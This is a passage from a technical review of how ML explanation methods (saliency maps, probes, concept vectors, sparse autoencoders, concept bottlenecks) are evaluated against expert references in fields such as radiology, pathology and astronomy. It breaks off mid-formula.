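On mass maps, random groups scored 0.551, and the best method, watershed, scored 0.559. Jin and colleagues suggest that the methods perform alike because these maps resemble terrain more than natural images. However, the scoring rule alone would produce much of this similarity. When groups cover the map without overlapping, the average share of void and cluster pixels is the same however one draws the groups, because every pixel counts once. Only purity can vary, and clusters are so rare that even the whole map is nearly pure. If 56% of the pixels were void and 1% were cluster, the whole map as a single group would score 0.53, and a perfect separation of the two would score 0.57. Every other grouping without gaps or overlaps would score between these values. CRAFT scored less than the whole map, which is possible only if its groups overlapped or left pixels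 out.

The politeness rule has a similar effect. The words in a group have to share a category, so merging words can lower the total score but never raise it. Single words scored highest, at 0.685, and the whole text scored 0.607, even though Jin and colleagues argue that single words are usually too small a unit to be meaningful. Single words also scored highest on emotion, at 0.118, compared with 0.091 for clustering.

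The scores differ more clearly on the supernova data. Clustering, which here merges stretches of time with similar measurements, scored 0.262 and Archipelago 0.257, while equal time slices scored at most 0.056 and random groups 0.036. Some ways of dividing a brightness record evidently fit the astronomers' rule much better than others. It is harder to judge whether 0.262 is a poor score, because no astronomer grouped the same observations, so there is no expert score for comparison.

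These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Jin and colleagues drew. The benchmark gives some evidence that common ways of dividing an input produce the wrong units, but it did not test whether popular attribution methods give high scores to the right evidence. Squares, quickshift, watershed and Segment Anything divide an image without using the model being explained. Of the image methods, only CRAFT and Archipelago were designed to explain a model's behaviour, and the comparison leaves out the popular methods LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and Grad-CAM. The groupings still matter for explanation because LIME often scores quickshift segments instead of pixels. If a segment contains half the liver and part of the gallbladder, a surgeon cannot tell from its score which organ mattered.

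### Heat maps and radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods and measured how well experts perform the same task. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, on X-rays from Stanford. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree.

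Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods. Grad-CAM performed best, and they studied it most thoroughly. It takes the grids of activity in a late layer of the network, weights each by its effect on the score for a disease, and adds them up. The researchers measured agreement with radiologists by IoU, after turning each heat map into an outline, and by hit rate, the share of findings for which the hottest pixel lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can differ widely. In one of their examples, the IoU is only 0.078 but the hottest pixel is a hit.

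In the July 2022 version of their preprint, Grad-CAM was on average 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists by IoU and 29.4% worse by hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% by IoU and 65.9% by hit rate, and was generally larger for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by IoU on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter), but did not significantly beat them on any finding by hit rate.

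The comparison favored the models in one respect because it counted only X-rays on which the model had correctly detected the finding. The radiologists also had an advantage because they knew which findings were present before they drew.

Heat maps could be inaccurate even when the model detected a finding well. The model was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.969. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a device than to a random one without. But the hottest pixel fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The model may have recognised devices from something else in the image, or the heat map may have misplaced evidence that the model used correctly.

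Eye-tracking data gave a more favourable result. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists and compared where they looked with heat maps. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. However, matching gaze is easier than finding a lesion, because the comparison did not separate one disease from another and people look at many places before deciding that nothing is wrong there.

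### Plausible maps for wrong predictions

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used the Stanford outlines again in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. One model was a convolutional network, the type Saporta and colleagues used, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer design. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest pixel of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. Results varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the NIH but thickening of the lung's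 lining in only 5.3% in Hanoi.

Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether doctors could use a heat map to tell that a prediction was wrong. They divided the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image area and called the result enrichment. For example, if the chest fills 60% of an image and receives 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1.

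Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false, so many findings needed a warning. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both true and false findings. At the NIH, enrichment separated true findings from false ones with an AUROC of 0.484, about as well as chance. The model's confidence, measured by how far its output exceeded the threshold for reporting a finding, had an AUROC of 0.646.

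In Hanoi, enrichment was somewhat informative, at 0.618, but confidence did better, at 0.685. Of the convolutional network's reported findings there, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every finding. A rule combining confidence with enrichment, fitted at the NIH, therefore gave enrichment the wrong sign for Hanoi and made error detection worse there.

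This is strong evidence against treating attention to the chest as a sign that a prediction is correct. It is weaker evidence against using more precise references, such as an outline of the lesion, because the chest is so large that a heat map can lie entirely on it and still miss the lesion. With the convolutional network, Grad-CAM located findings at Stanford more often when the model had detected them, with a hit rate of 68.7% compared with 54.1% for all outlined findings. An outline of the lesion might therefore provide information that an outline of the chest does not, but nobody has a lesion outline for a new patient whose diagnosis is still in doubt.

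### Ratings and marked passages

Experts can also rate the importance of features that already have names. *SancScreen* (Jakobs, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) presents data on about a million international payments that a bank's software had checked against sanctions. Each payment has 19 features, such as whether a name or an address matched a list. Specialists rated every feature of 753 payments from −3 (strong evidence for stopping the payment) to +3 (strong evidence for letting it through), with 0 for no evidence either way.

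The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network to make the same decision, and explained them with eight configurations of LIME, SHAP and related methods. They compared the experts' ratings with the attributions using three distances, which measure different kinds of agreement. For example, if the experts rate four features (+3, 0, 0, −1) and a method gives them (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3), the order is nearly the same, so the rank-based distance is only 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two lists, is about 0.04. The third distance compares only whether each score is positive, negative or zero. It is 0.33 because the method gave small nonzero scores to two features that the experts considered irrelevant.

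One configuration of SHAP, which removes a feature by setting its value to 0, did well with both models. Integrated Gradients also did well with the neural network, where it started from the same all-zero input. Jakobs and colleagues suspected that the use of zeros explained these results, which is likely because most of the features are yes-or-no indicators. If an indicator is already 0, setting it to 0 changes nothing, so the method gives it a score of 0. Wherever the experts also saw no evidence in a missing match, the method would agree with them regardless of how the model works.

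A second test used one feature, the number of internal lists containing information about the payment, which the experts had rated as irrelevant in 96% of cases. The two methods that had come closest to the experts overall were now among the worst, because they seldom gave this feature a score near 0. Even the better methods often gave it some importance, which led Jakobs and colleagues to suspect that the models really were using it. If so, the methods that did worse on this test correctly reflected the models' behaviour.

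For text, the usual reference is a passage that a person has marked as the reason for an answer. In 2019, DeYoung and colleagues combined several data sets of such passages into a benchmark called ERASER. In 2024, Chaleshtori and colleagues reviewed more than 50 language data sets and found only four, including ERASER, suitable for testing explanations with human users on realistic tasks. Jin and colleagues object that such benchmarks do not necessarily reflect expert knowledge. For example, marking the sentence that answers a question about a story requires careful reading but no specialist training.

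Agreement can be low even on ordinary reading tasks. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME on MultiRC, a set of reading questions that is also part of ERASER. The fifth of the words that LIME scored highest had an IoU of 0.177 with the evidence people had marked. If both selections were the same length, they would share about 30% of their words. The model's error rate rose from 31.8% with the full text to 47.5% with only LIME's selected words, so LIME had missed much of what the model needed as well as much of what people had marked.

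### Groups learned without expert labels

You and colleagues proposed a different approach, in which the model has to make its prediction from groups. Sum-of-Parts starts with an existing trained model and adds two components. The first looks at the input and proposes up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features. The original model, which stays unchanged, then makes a separate prediction from each group with everything else blanked out. The second component gives each group a weight, setting many weights to 0, and the final prediction is the weighted sum:

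f(x) = c₁y₁ + … + cₘyₘ,

where yᵢ is the prediction from group i and cᵢ is its weight. If two groups predict 0.2 and 0.6 and each has a weight of 0.5, they contribute 0.1 and 0.3 to a prediction of 0.4. Training uses only the correct answers, so no expert tells the system what a good group looks like.

You et al. also proved that groups are necessary for this kind of model. Suppose the correct output is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. A model that adds separate contributions, a for the first feature and b for the second, needs a = 0 and b = 0 because the output is 0 when only one feature is present. But it also needs a + b = 1. Whatever the values of a and b, the errors over these three cases add up to at least 1. A model with one group containing both features can give that group a contribution of 1 and make no error. More generally, a function that is a sum of m products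 needs at most m groups.

The test on cosmic maps compared the learned groups with voids and clusters. You et al. describe the learned groups as interpretable and say that they and their weights offered new insights about galaxy formation. For comparison, they gave the model only the 20% of each map that LIME scored highest. This raised the model's mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.049, and the selected regions scored 0.375 for purity.

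A match with voids or clusters would mean more here than it does for quickshift, because Sum-of-Parts learned its groups by how well they helped predict the properties of the universe. The weighted sum also shows exactly how much each group contributed. But, as with other group scores, the weights do not show which pixels inside a group mattered. The first component also takes the entire map as input when it selects the groups, so a group's shape could carry information about pixels outside the group. You et al. recognised this risk and tested for it.

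### Method, model or reference

Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the heat-map method caused the poor agreement with radiologists. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that good agreement can be just as ambiguous, because a faulty explanation method can make a flawed model appear sensible. Changing one part of the comparison while holding the rest fixed can narrow down the cause.

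Some of the disagreement comes from the explanation methods. Chapagai and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to the same transformer. Enrichment calculated from LIME and from SHAP correlated moderately (0.51 to 0.62), but enrichment from Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with the other two (0.08 to 0.22). The transformer's hit rate of 38.1% may therefore reflect a weakness of Grad-CAM more than of the model.

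Agreement with experts also depends on the model. Using the same explanation method and radiologists' outlines, Saporta and colleagues found that averaging many networks gave a higher IoU than the best single network for all ten findings. In the sanctions data, the payment models seem to have treated matches involving banks as a reason to let a payment through, although the experts considered them irrelevant or a reason to stop it. The pattern appeared across different explanation methods and in both models, so an error in any one method is an unlikely cause. The models may have learned something wrong, or the payments may contain a real pattern that the experts had not noticed.

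Finally, the reference can be too loose or mistaken. Finzel, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition*, studied models that recognise facial movements such as a wrinkled nose. They calculated the share of positive attribution that fell inside the relevant part of the face, and compared rectangular boxes with polygons that follow the facial muscles and features more closely. A box that encloses the polygon can never give a lower score than the polygon. If 40% of the positive attribution falls inside the polygon and another 30% falls on cheek and background that only the box includes, the model scores 0.4 with the polygon and 0.7 with the box. Finzel and colleagues treat 0.5 as the point at which most of the evidence lies in the right place, so the same heat map would fail with the polygon and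 pass with the box.

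## Matching a model's internal features to expert catalogues

A heat map shows which part of an image may have influenced a model, but not what the model detected there. If the map covers the heart on an X-ray, the model may be responding to the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker wire in front of it. To find out which concepts a model represents, researchers compare its internal activity with a catalogue of labelled concepts.

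### Labels for single units

Each unit in a convolutional network scans the image for one pattern and produces a coarse grid of activity showing where the pattern occurs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these grids with regions that people had labelled. Its catalogue, Broden, covers more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps.

The method runs every picture through the network and finds the activity level that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. It then enlarges the unit's activity grid to the size of each picture and marks the pixels above that level as the unit's mask. To calculate the IoU between the unit and a concept, it divides the total overlap between the masks and the concept's outlines across all pictures by the total area covered by either. The unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU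 if that IoU is above 0.04.

The threshold is low partly because the masks are small. Suppose people fill 10% of the total area and a unit's mask covers 0.5%. Even if every active pixel falls on a person, the IoU is 0.5/10 = 0.05. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even with this low threshold, only a small fraction of units pass in the network with the best results, and only about a quarter of the catalogue's concepts match any unit.

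The method cannot recognise a concept missing from the catalogue. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) therefore replaces the human outlines with those of a segmentation model that accepts any list of names. It also matches units to combinations of concepts, such as "white cats or dogs". For the units' strongest activity, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. The higher score does not show that the model's outlines are more accurate, because the segmentation model and the network being examined can make the same mistakes. A surgeon could add "hepatocystic triangle" to the list, but would still have to check that the segmentation model could find it.

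Bau and colleagues also tested whether the matches were a coincidence. They randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a blend of all the original ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so training had aligned some individual units with concepts. But the rest of the network could reverse the rotation and produce the same outputs. A layer with few detectors may therefore contain as much information about the concepts as a layer with many, spread over more units.

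### Directions and sensitivity

A probe can find a concept that is spread over many units. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures. They record one layer's activity for each picture and train a linear probe to separate the two sets, for which about 30 examples can be enough. The concept activation vector, v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between the sets, pointing towards the striped pictures.

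The next step measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to that direction. If f(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, and h converts that activity into a score for "zebra", the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h shows how the zebra score responds to a small change in each unit. For example, if the gradient in a layer with two units is (0.2, −0.1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra picture scores 1.

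Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. They used the method to find where a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, departed from a specialist's knowledge.

One of their examples suggests a weakness. They built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes. The vector had presumably captured business suits, which are common in pictures of executives but not part of what defines an executive.

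### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can perform by relying on such associations. Using a standard image network and 148 kinds of object from Broden, they trained an ordinary probe for each object on 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that did not. They then ran each probe on further pictures without the object until it had produced 50 false positives.

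These 50 mistakes became the "positive" examples for a second probe. To train a probe for horses, for instance, the researchers labelled 50 horseless pictures as horses and contrasted them with ordinary horseless pictures. They then tested both probes on new pictures, half of which contained a horse. Over all 148 objects, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained without pictures of the object were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

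A probe can therefore be fairly accurate without having learned the concept. The result is weaker evidence that ordinary probes rely on the same associations. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of "sink" and "toilet", and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took this as a sign of shared spurious cues. But the first probe selected the second probe's examples, so some similarity was inevitable. Some of the first probe's mistakes may also have been reasonable, such as taking a mule for a horse.

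A separate test supports their interpretation more directly. They replaced the background of each test picture with a random one, so a horse might stand on a beach instead of in a pasture. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 0.829 to 0.551, close to chance. Some of the drop may come from the artificial look of the edited pictures, but much of what the probes had learned was evidently about the background.

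The researchers tried two main remedies. The first remedy gives each unit a single weight for the whole picture, whereas an ordinary probe can give the same unit different weights in different places. The ordinary probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners, perhaps because they tend to show sky. The second remedy trains the probe to reproduce the object's outline. A mixed probe averages the vectors of an ordinary probe and an outline probe.

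| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary, one weight per unit | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Outline | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Outline, one weight per unit | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Mixed, one weight per unit | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

The outline probes depend least on the background, but they are much less accurate on normal pictures and need outlines for training. The mixed probe with one weight per unit is a reasonable compromise. None of the remedies solves the problem, since even the best probe was right only 61% of the time with new backgrounds.

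Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend reporting such tests alongside accuracy and mapping which parts of the picture each probe relies on. The maps revealed the reliance on upper corners, which other visualisations had missed. The researchers also suggest training on difficult counterexamples. For detecting an enlarged heart, these would include X-rays that show a pacemaker but a normal-sized heart.

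### Features that need no labels

A sparse autoencoder avoids teaching the concept to the probe, because the labels come in only after training. It rewrites a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each vᵢ is a fixed direction and each fᵢ is the activity of one feature, which is usually 0. The original model stays unchanged, unlike models that developers train to contain expert concepts.

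BioScore, the benchmark that Vilars and colleagues built from gene maps, applies this method to encoders for tissue images. An encoder converts a small patch of an image into an embedding, which other models can use for diagnosis. The team trained autoencoders for each encoder on 1.29 million patches, each 120 micrometres wide, and compared the features with gene maps on 112,056 patches from 27 tissue sections.

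To build the gene maps, the researchers started with 1.78 million CellMarker entries. They kept markers that at least two papers had reported and that the instrument could measure, dropped cell types that were too faint in the data, and merged those with nearly identical maps. This left 52 cell identities, 31 of them immune cells. For each patch, they divided each marker gene's count by the count expected from the patch's total number of transcripts. A cell identity's score is the average base-2 logarithm of its markers' ratios, with negative averages set to 0. If every plasma-cell marker in a patch is four times as common as expected, the patch scores about 2 for plasma cells.

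Vilars and colleagues cluster features with similar directions vᵢ into 3,000 groups, so that every encoder has the same number of candidates to match against each cell identity. The autoencoders have between 6,144 and 20,480 features, depending on the encoder's embedding size. BioScore keeps only the best match for each cell identity, so without grouping, an encoder with more features would be more likely to get a good match by luck. A group's activity in a patch is its share of the total feature activity there.

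The precaution of grouping made little difference. Without it, each encoder's score changed by at most 0.008 and the ranking stayed the same. However, using only 50 groups lowered the average score from 0.315 to 0.084, presumably because each group then mixed several kinds of cell.

**Correlation and impurity.** For each group g and cell identity s, the benchmark calculates the correlation ρ(g, s) between the group's activity and the gene map for s. A high correlation does not show that the group is specific to one cell type, because different cells often occur together. A group that responds to inflamed tissue in general could correlate with plasma cells, B cells and T cells.

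Some correlation with neighbouring cell types is unavoidable. If a group followed only plasma cells, its correlation with B cells would be ρ(plasma, B) × ρ(g, plasma). The benchmark penalises only the excess over this amount. For each other identity s′,

excess(s′) = max(0, ρ(g, s′) − ρ(s, s′) · ρ(g, s)).

The impurity U is the square root of the average squared excess, and the group's quality is

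Q(g, s) = ρ(g, s) − 3U(g, s).

Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and the plasma-cell and B-cell maps have a correlation of 0.5. The expected correlation between the group and B cells is 0.3. If the actual correlation is 0.4, the excess is 0.1. If the catalogue has one other cell type, with an excess of 0, then the impurity is U = √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.071 and the score is Q ≈ 0.6 − 0.21 = 0.39. A group with a correlation of 0.5 with plasma cells and no impurity would score 0.5 and become the match for plasma cells instead.

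Vilars and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by counting how many different groups the 52 identities matched. Without the penalty, they matched only 34 to 43, so some groups were matched to several kinds of cell. With a weight of 3, they matched 46 to 51, and higher weights added few more. The choice hardly affects the comparison between encoders, which ranked the same at every weight tested from 0.25 to 3.75.

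An encoder's BioScore is the mean of its average Q in each of five cell classes. Averaging by class first keeps the 31 immune identities from dominating the score. The eight encoders trained on pathology images scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the three trained on everyday photographs scored between 0.214 and 0.232. The top six pathology encoders were within 0.017 of one another.

### How much a BioScore match establishes

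To check the ranking, Vilars and colleagues trained ordinary probes to predict the gene maps from the embeddings. They tested each probe on tissue sections not used to train it, which was possible for 27 of the identities. The two methods gave the same order for 50 of the 55 pairs of encoders, a Kendall rank correlation of 0.82.

This agreement is less impressive than it seems, because 24 of the pairs compare a pathology encoder with a photograph encoder, and those differences are large. For individual cell identities, the methods often ranked the pathology encoders differently, and for 10 of the 27 identities, including B cells and mast cells, their rankings tended to run in opposite directions. BioScore is therefore better at comparing encoders overall than at showing which one best represents a particular cell identity.

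Scores for single identities also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. One encoder's score for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 over five training runs, apparently because a dedicated feature formed in only some runs. Vilars and colleagues advise averaging scores over several runs.

BioScore also picks the best of 3,000 groups using the same tissue sections it scores them on, so the matches look better than they would on new tissue. The pancreatic cells may be an example. The best encoder's group had a correlation of 0.71 with the map of these cells, but the probe for the same encoder reached only 0.29 on unseen sections. The comparison between encoders is still fair because they all have the same advantage, but 0.71 may overstate how well the group would find these cells in another patient.

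Training without labels does not remove the objection to probes either. A feature may track something that accompanies a cell type, such as the surrounding tissue or the way the cell takes up the stain. The impurity penalty can detect this only if the accompanying factor is one of the other 51 identities. The photograph encoders did about as well as the pathology encoders on T cells, B cells and ovarian cancer cells, so some matches do not require pathology-specific training. No encoder had a group that tracked mast cells or CD56+ natural killer cells, for which average correlations were 0.04 or less.

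### Organs, fish and butterflies

In a study of CT and MRI scans, specialised medical training did not make a model's features correspond more clearly to single concepts. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, scored each feature using the ten images that activated it most strongly. The score combined how similar the images' lists of visible organs were with how few organs appeared, and higher values mean that a feature corresponds more clearly to one concept. A general-purpose encoder scored 0.356 to 0.714 across 32 autoencoder settings, while a medical encoder scored 0.036 to 0.394.

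The researchers also tested an untrained copy of the medical encoder with random weights, which scored 0.038 to 0.202. This control is useful because an autoencoder can reconstruct an untrained network's activity quite accurately, even though that activity contains little about anatomy. One weakness of the measure is that a feature that recognised one patient's scan would look as if it represented an anatomical concept, because the 909,873 images are slices of only 1,844 scans and neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs. Wesp and colleagues acknowledge that experts still need to evaluate the features.

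Comparing features with outlined body parts is a stricter test. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on 56,300 pictures of fish, then searched for features that matched ten expert-labelled parts, such as the head and the dorsal fin. They measured each match by average precision, which is high when the patches that activate a feature most strongly belong to the right part. The mean over the ten parts was 0.543, and seven parts reached at least 0.3. Parts that covered few patches were harder to find, which is a drawback for medicine, where important signs may be small or rare.

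Beattie and colleagues also studied pairs of butterflies from different species that have evolved to look almost identical. They ranked features by how well each separated the two butterflies in a pair, and a specialist examined the top five for each of three pairs. For each pair, three to five of these features matched traits that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing. The others might be traits that experts have not described, or irrelevant details of the specimens. One highly ranked picture showed a butterfly with the wrong species label.

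Matches were much rarer in MAIRA-2, a language model that drafts radiology reports from chest X-rays. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) extracted 16,384 features from it in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of when it was active, and the researchers tested whether the description could predict the feature's activity in new cases. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had a description that did this well, while 46% scored below chance. The successful descriptions included chest tubes and a twisted or calcified aorta, but also the use of the word "however".

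The low figure may be partly due to the method, because the language model that wrote the descriptions was given only text, not the X-rays. A feature for a subtle shadow could appear meaningless from the text alone. Even so, a list of well-matched features can mislead readers about a model if it leaves out how many features matched nothing.

### Representing a concept and using it

A model can represent a concept without using it. The encoders in BioScore don't make diagnoses, and a classifier trained on their embeddings could ignore the parts that track plasma cells. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises the same objection to Network Dissection, which does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

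As with groups of inputs, researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by setting the feature's activity to 0 or increasing it. The sensitivity S(x) estimates the effect of a very small increase.

But even a successful intervention shows only that the model uses a direction, which may not represent the concept the researchers had in mind. Suppose a layer has one unit for an enlarged heart and another for a hospital's tag. Because the two usually occur together, a probe for "enlarged heart" learns the direction (0.8, 0.6). If the model's diagnosis depends only on the tag, its gradient is (0, 1), and S = 0.6 for every X-ray. The TCAV score is then 1, the maximum, even though the model does not use the concept. Comparison with random pictures would not reveal the mistake, because the effect is real and consistent. The researchers would have to test the direction on X-rays with a tag and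 a normal heart.

Bouzid and colleagues added ten times a feature's direction to MAIRA-2's internal activity while it wrote a report. Strengthening a feature for fluid around the lungs, for example, should have added that finding to the report and changed nothing else. Another language model judged the changes. For the most precise feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. About 35% of reports did not change, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. Strengthening a feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added the finding of a collapsed lung to one report.

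MAIRA-2 may still use the concepts despite these failures. An intervention cannot add fluid around the lungs to a report that already mentions it on both sides, and a feature may combine several concepts or have the wrong description. But the intervention on the collapsed-lung feature showed that its description, which had predicted when the feature was active, did not predict its effect.

Intervention can also help remove a spurious cue. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years. They scanned the same tissue samples on two scanners and identified which of an autoencoder's 3,840 features best distinguished the scanners. They then set these features to 0 and trained a new classifier on the rest.

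The benefit was small. On images from the two scanners, the average AUROC was 0.684 with the original embeddings, 0.693 with all the autoencoder's features and 0.696 after removing 256 of them. On tissue prepared or scanned in other ways, the original embeddings scored 0.614, and removing 256 features gave 0.610. Only removing 3,500 features improved the score, to 0.622, and even then performance on thinly cut tissue was worse than with the original embeddings.

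The improvement may come from the classifier being simpler with so many features removed, and not from the loss of information about the scanner. Removing 3,500 features at random would help to separate the two explanations. Because Witte and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, their results do not show whether an existing classifier relies on the scanner features.

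## Training models to use expert groups

Setting unwanted features to 0 after training did little to improve the prostate-cancer model. Developers can also intervene during training, by penalising a model for relying on inputs outside an expert's mask, making it predict named concepts before the label, or connecting its units according to a catalogue such as a list of gene sets.

### Penalties based on expert masks

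Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for using the wrong inputs. For each training example n, an expert supplies a mask Aₙ with a 1 for every feature that should *not* matter, the reverse of the masks for expert features. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ log p(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [ Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₖ(xₙ) ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²,

where p(yₙ) is the probability the model gives to the correct class, pₖ its probability for class k, and θ its weights. The first term rewards right answers and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term grows when a small change to a forbidden feature would change the model's output. With λ₁ = 1000, the value in many of their experiments, a gradient of 0.1 at a single forbidden pixel adds 10 to the loss.

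They tried this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as forbidden, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on unaltered digits. In a second experiment, they added flower measurements to records of breast tumours. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data, but penalised models did almost equally well with and without them.

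Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same spurious cue, because the penalised model scores lower. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

The researchers had planted both cues and knew exactly where to put the masks. For an expert who does not know which inputs to forbid, the researchers propose training a model, forbidding the inputs with the largest gradients, training another model, and repeating the process. The expert then picks the model with the best reasons for its predictions. On the digits, one extra round was enough to recover normal accuracy. An expert might use this procedure to reject a model like one the researchers describe, which treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients because hospitals had given asthmatic patients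 better care.

However, the penalty can miss a model's use of the square, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the output jumped between two shades of grey that occur in the data but stayed flat around each of them, the gradient would be 0 at every training example, and the model could still use the square to predict the digit.

### Concepts before the label

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns an X-ray into concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction. They trained it in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g comes first and f learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to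 minimise

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y is the error on the label, L_C the error on one concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

The main experiment used 36,369 knee X-rays to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The concepts were ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake, was 0.418 with joint or sequential training, 0.435 with independent training and 0.441 for a standard network without concepts. The sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data.

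The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here, probably because radiologists use these ten features to assign the grade. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

An expert can correct a bottleneck model by overwriting a concept score. Koh and colleagues simulated this using existing annotations instead of a radiologist. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the annotated values reduced the error on knee X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The gain is large because most of the error comes from predicting the concepts from the X-ray. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that a predictor given the true values of all ten concepts had an error of 0.16.

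Correcting the concept scores does not always improve predictions. When λ was lowered to 0.01, the joint model was trained mostly to predict the label, and its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named for. Supplying the true concepts then made its predictions slightly worse.

To test the models on shifted data, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species appeared against its own type of background in training and a different type in the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the joint and independent models each misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so during training the colour appeared against many backgrounds and the background was a poor guide to it. An error rate of almost half is still bad. Koh and colleagues also do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to protect against background changes.

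### Networks wired by gene sets

Biologists have sorted genes into pathways, sets of genes that take part in the same process, such as repairing DNA. A pathway-structured network has one unit for each pathway and connects it only to that pathway's genes. If M is a table with Mⱼᵢ = 1 when gene i belongs to pathway j and 0 otherwise, the activity of the pathway units is

h = φ((M ∘ W)x),

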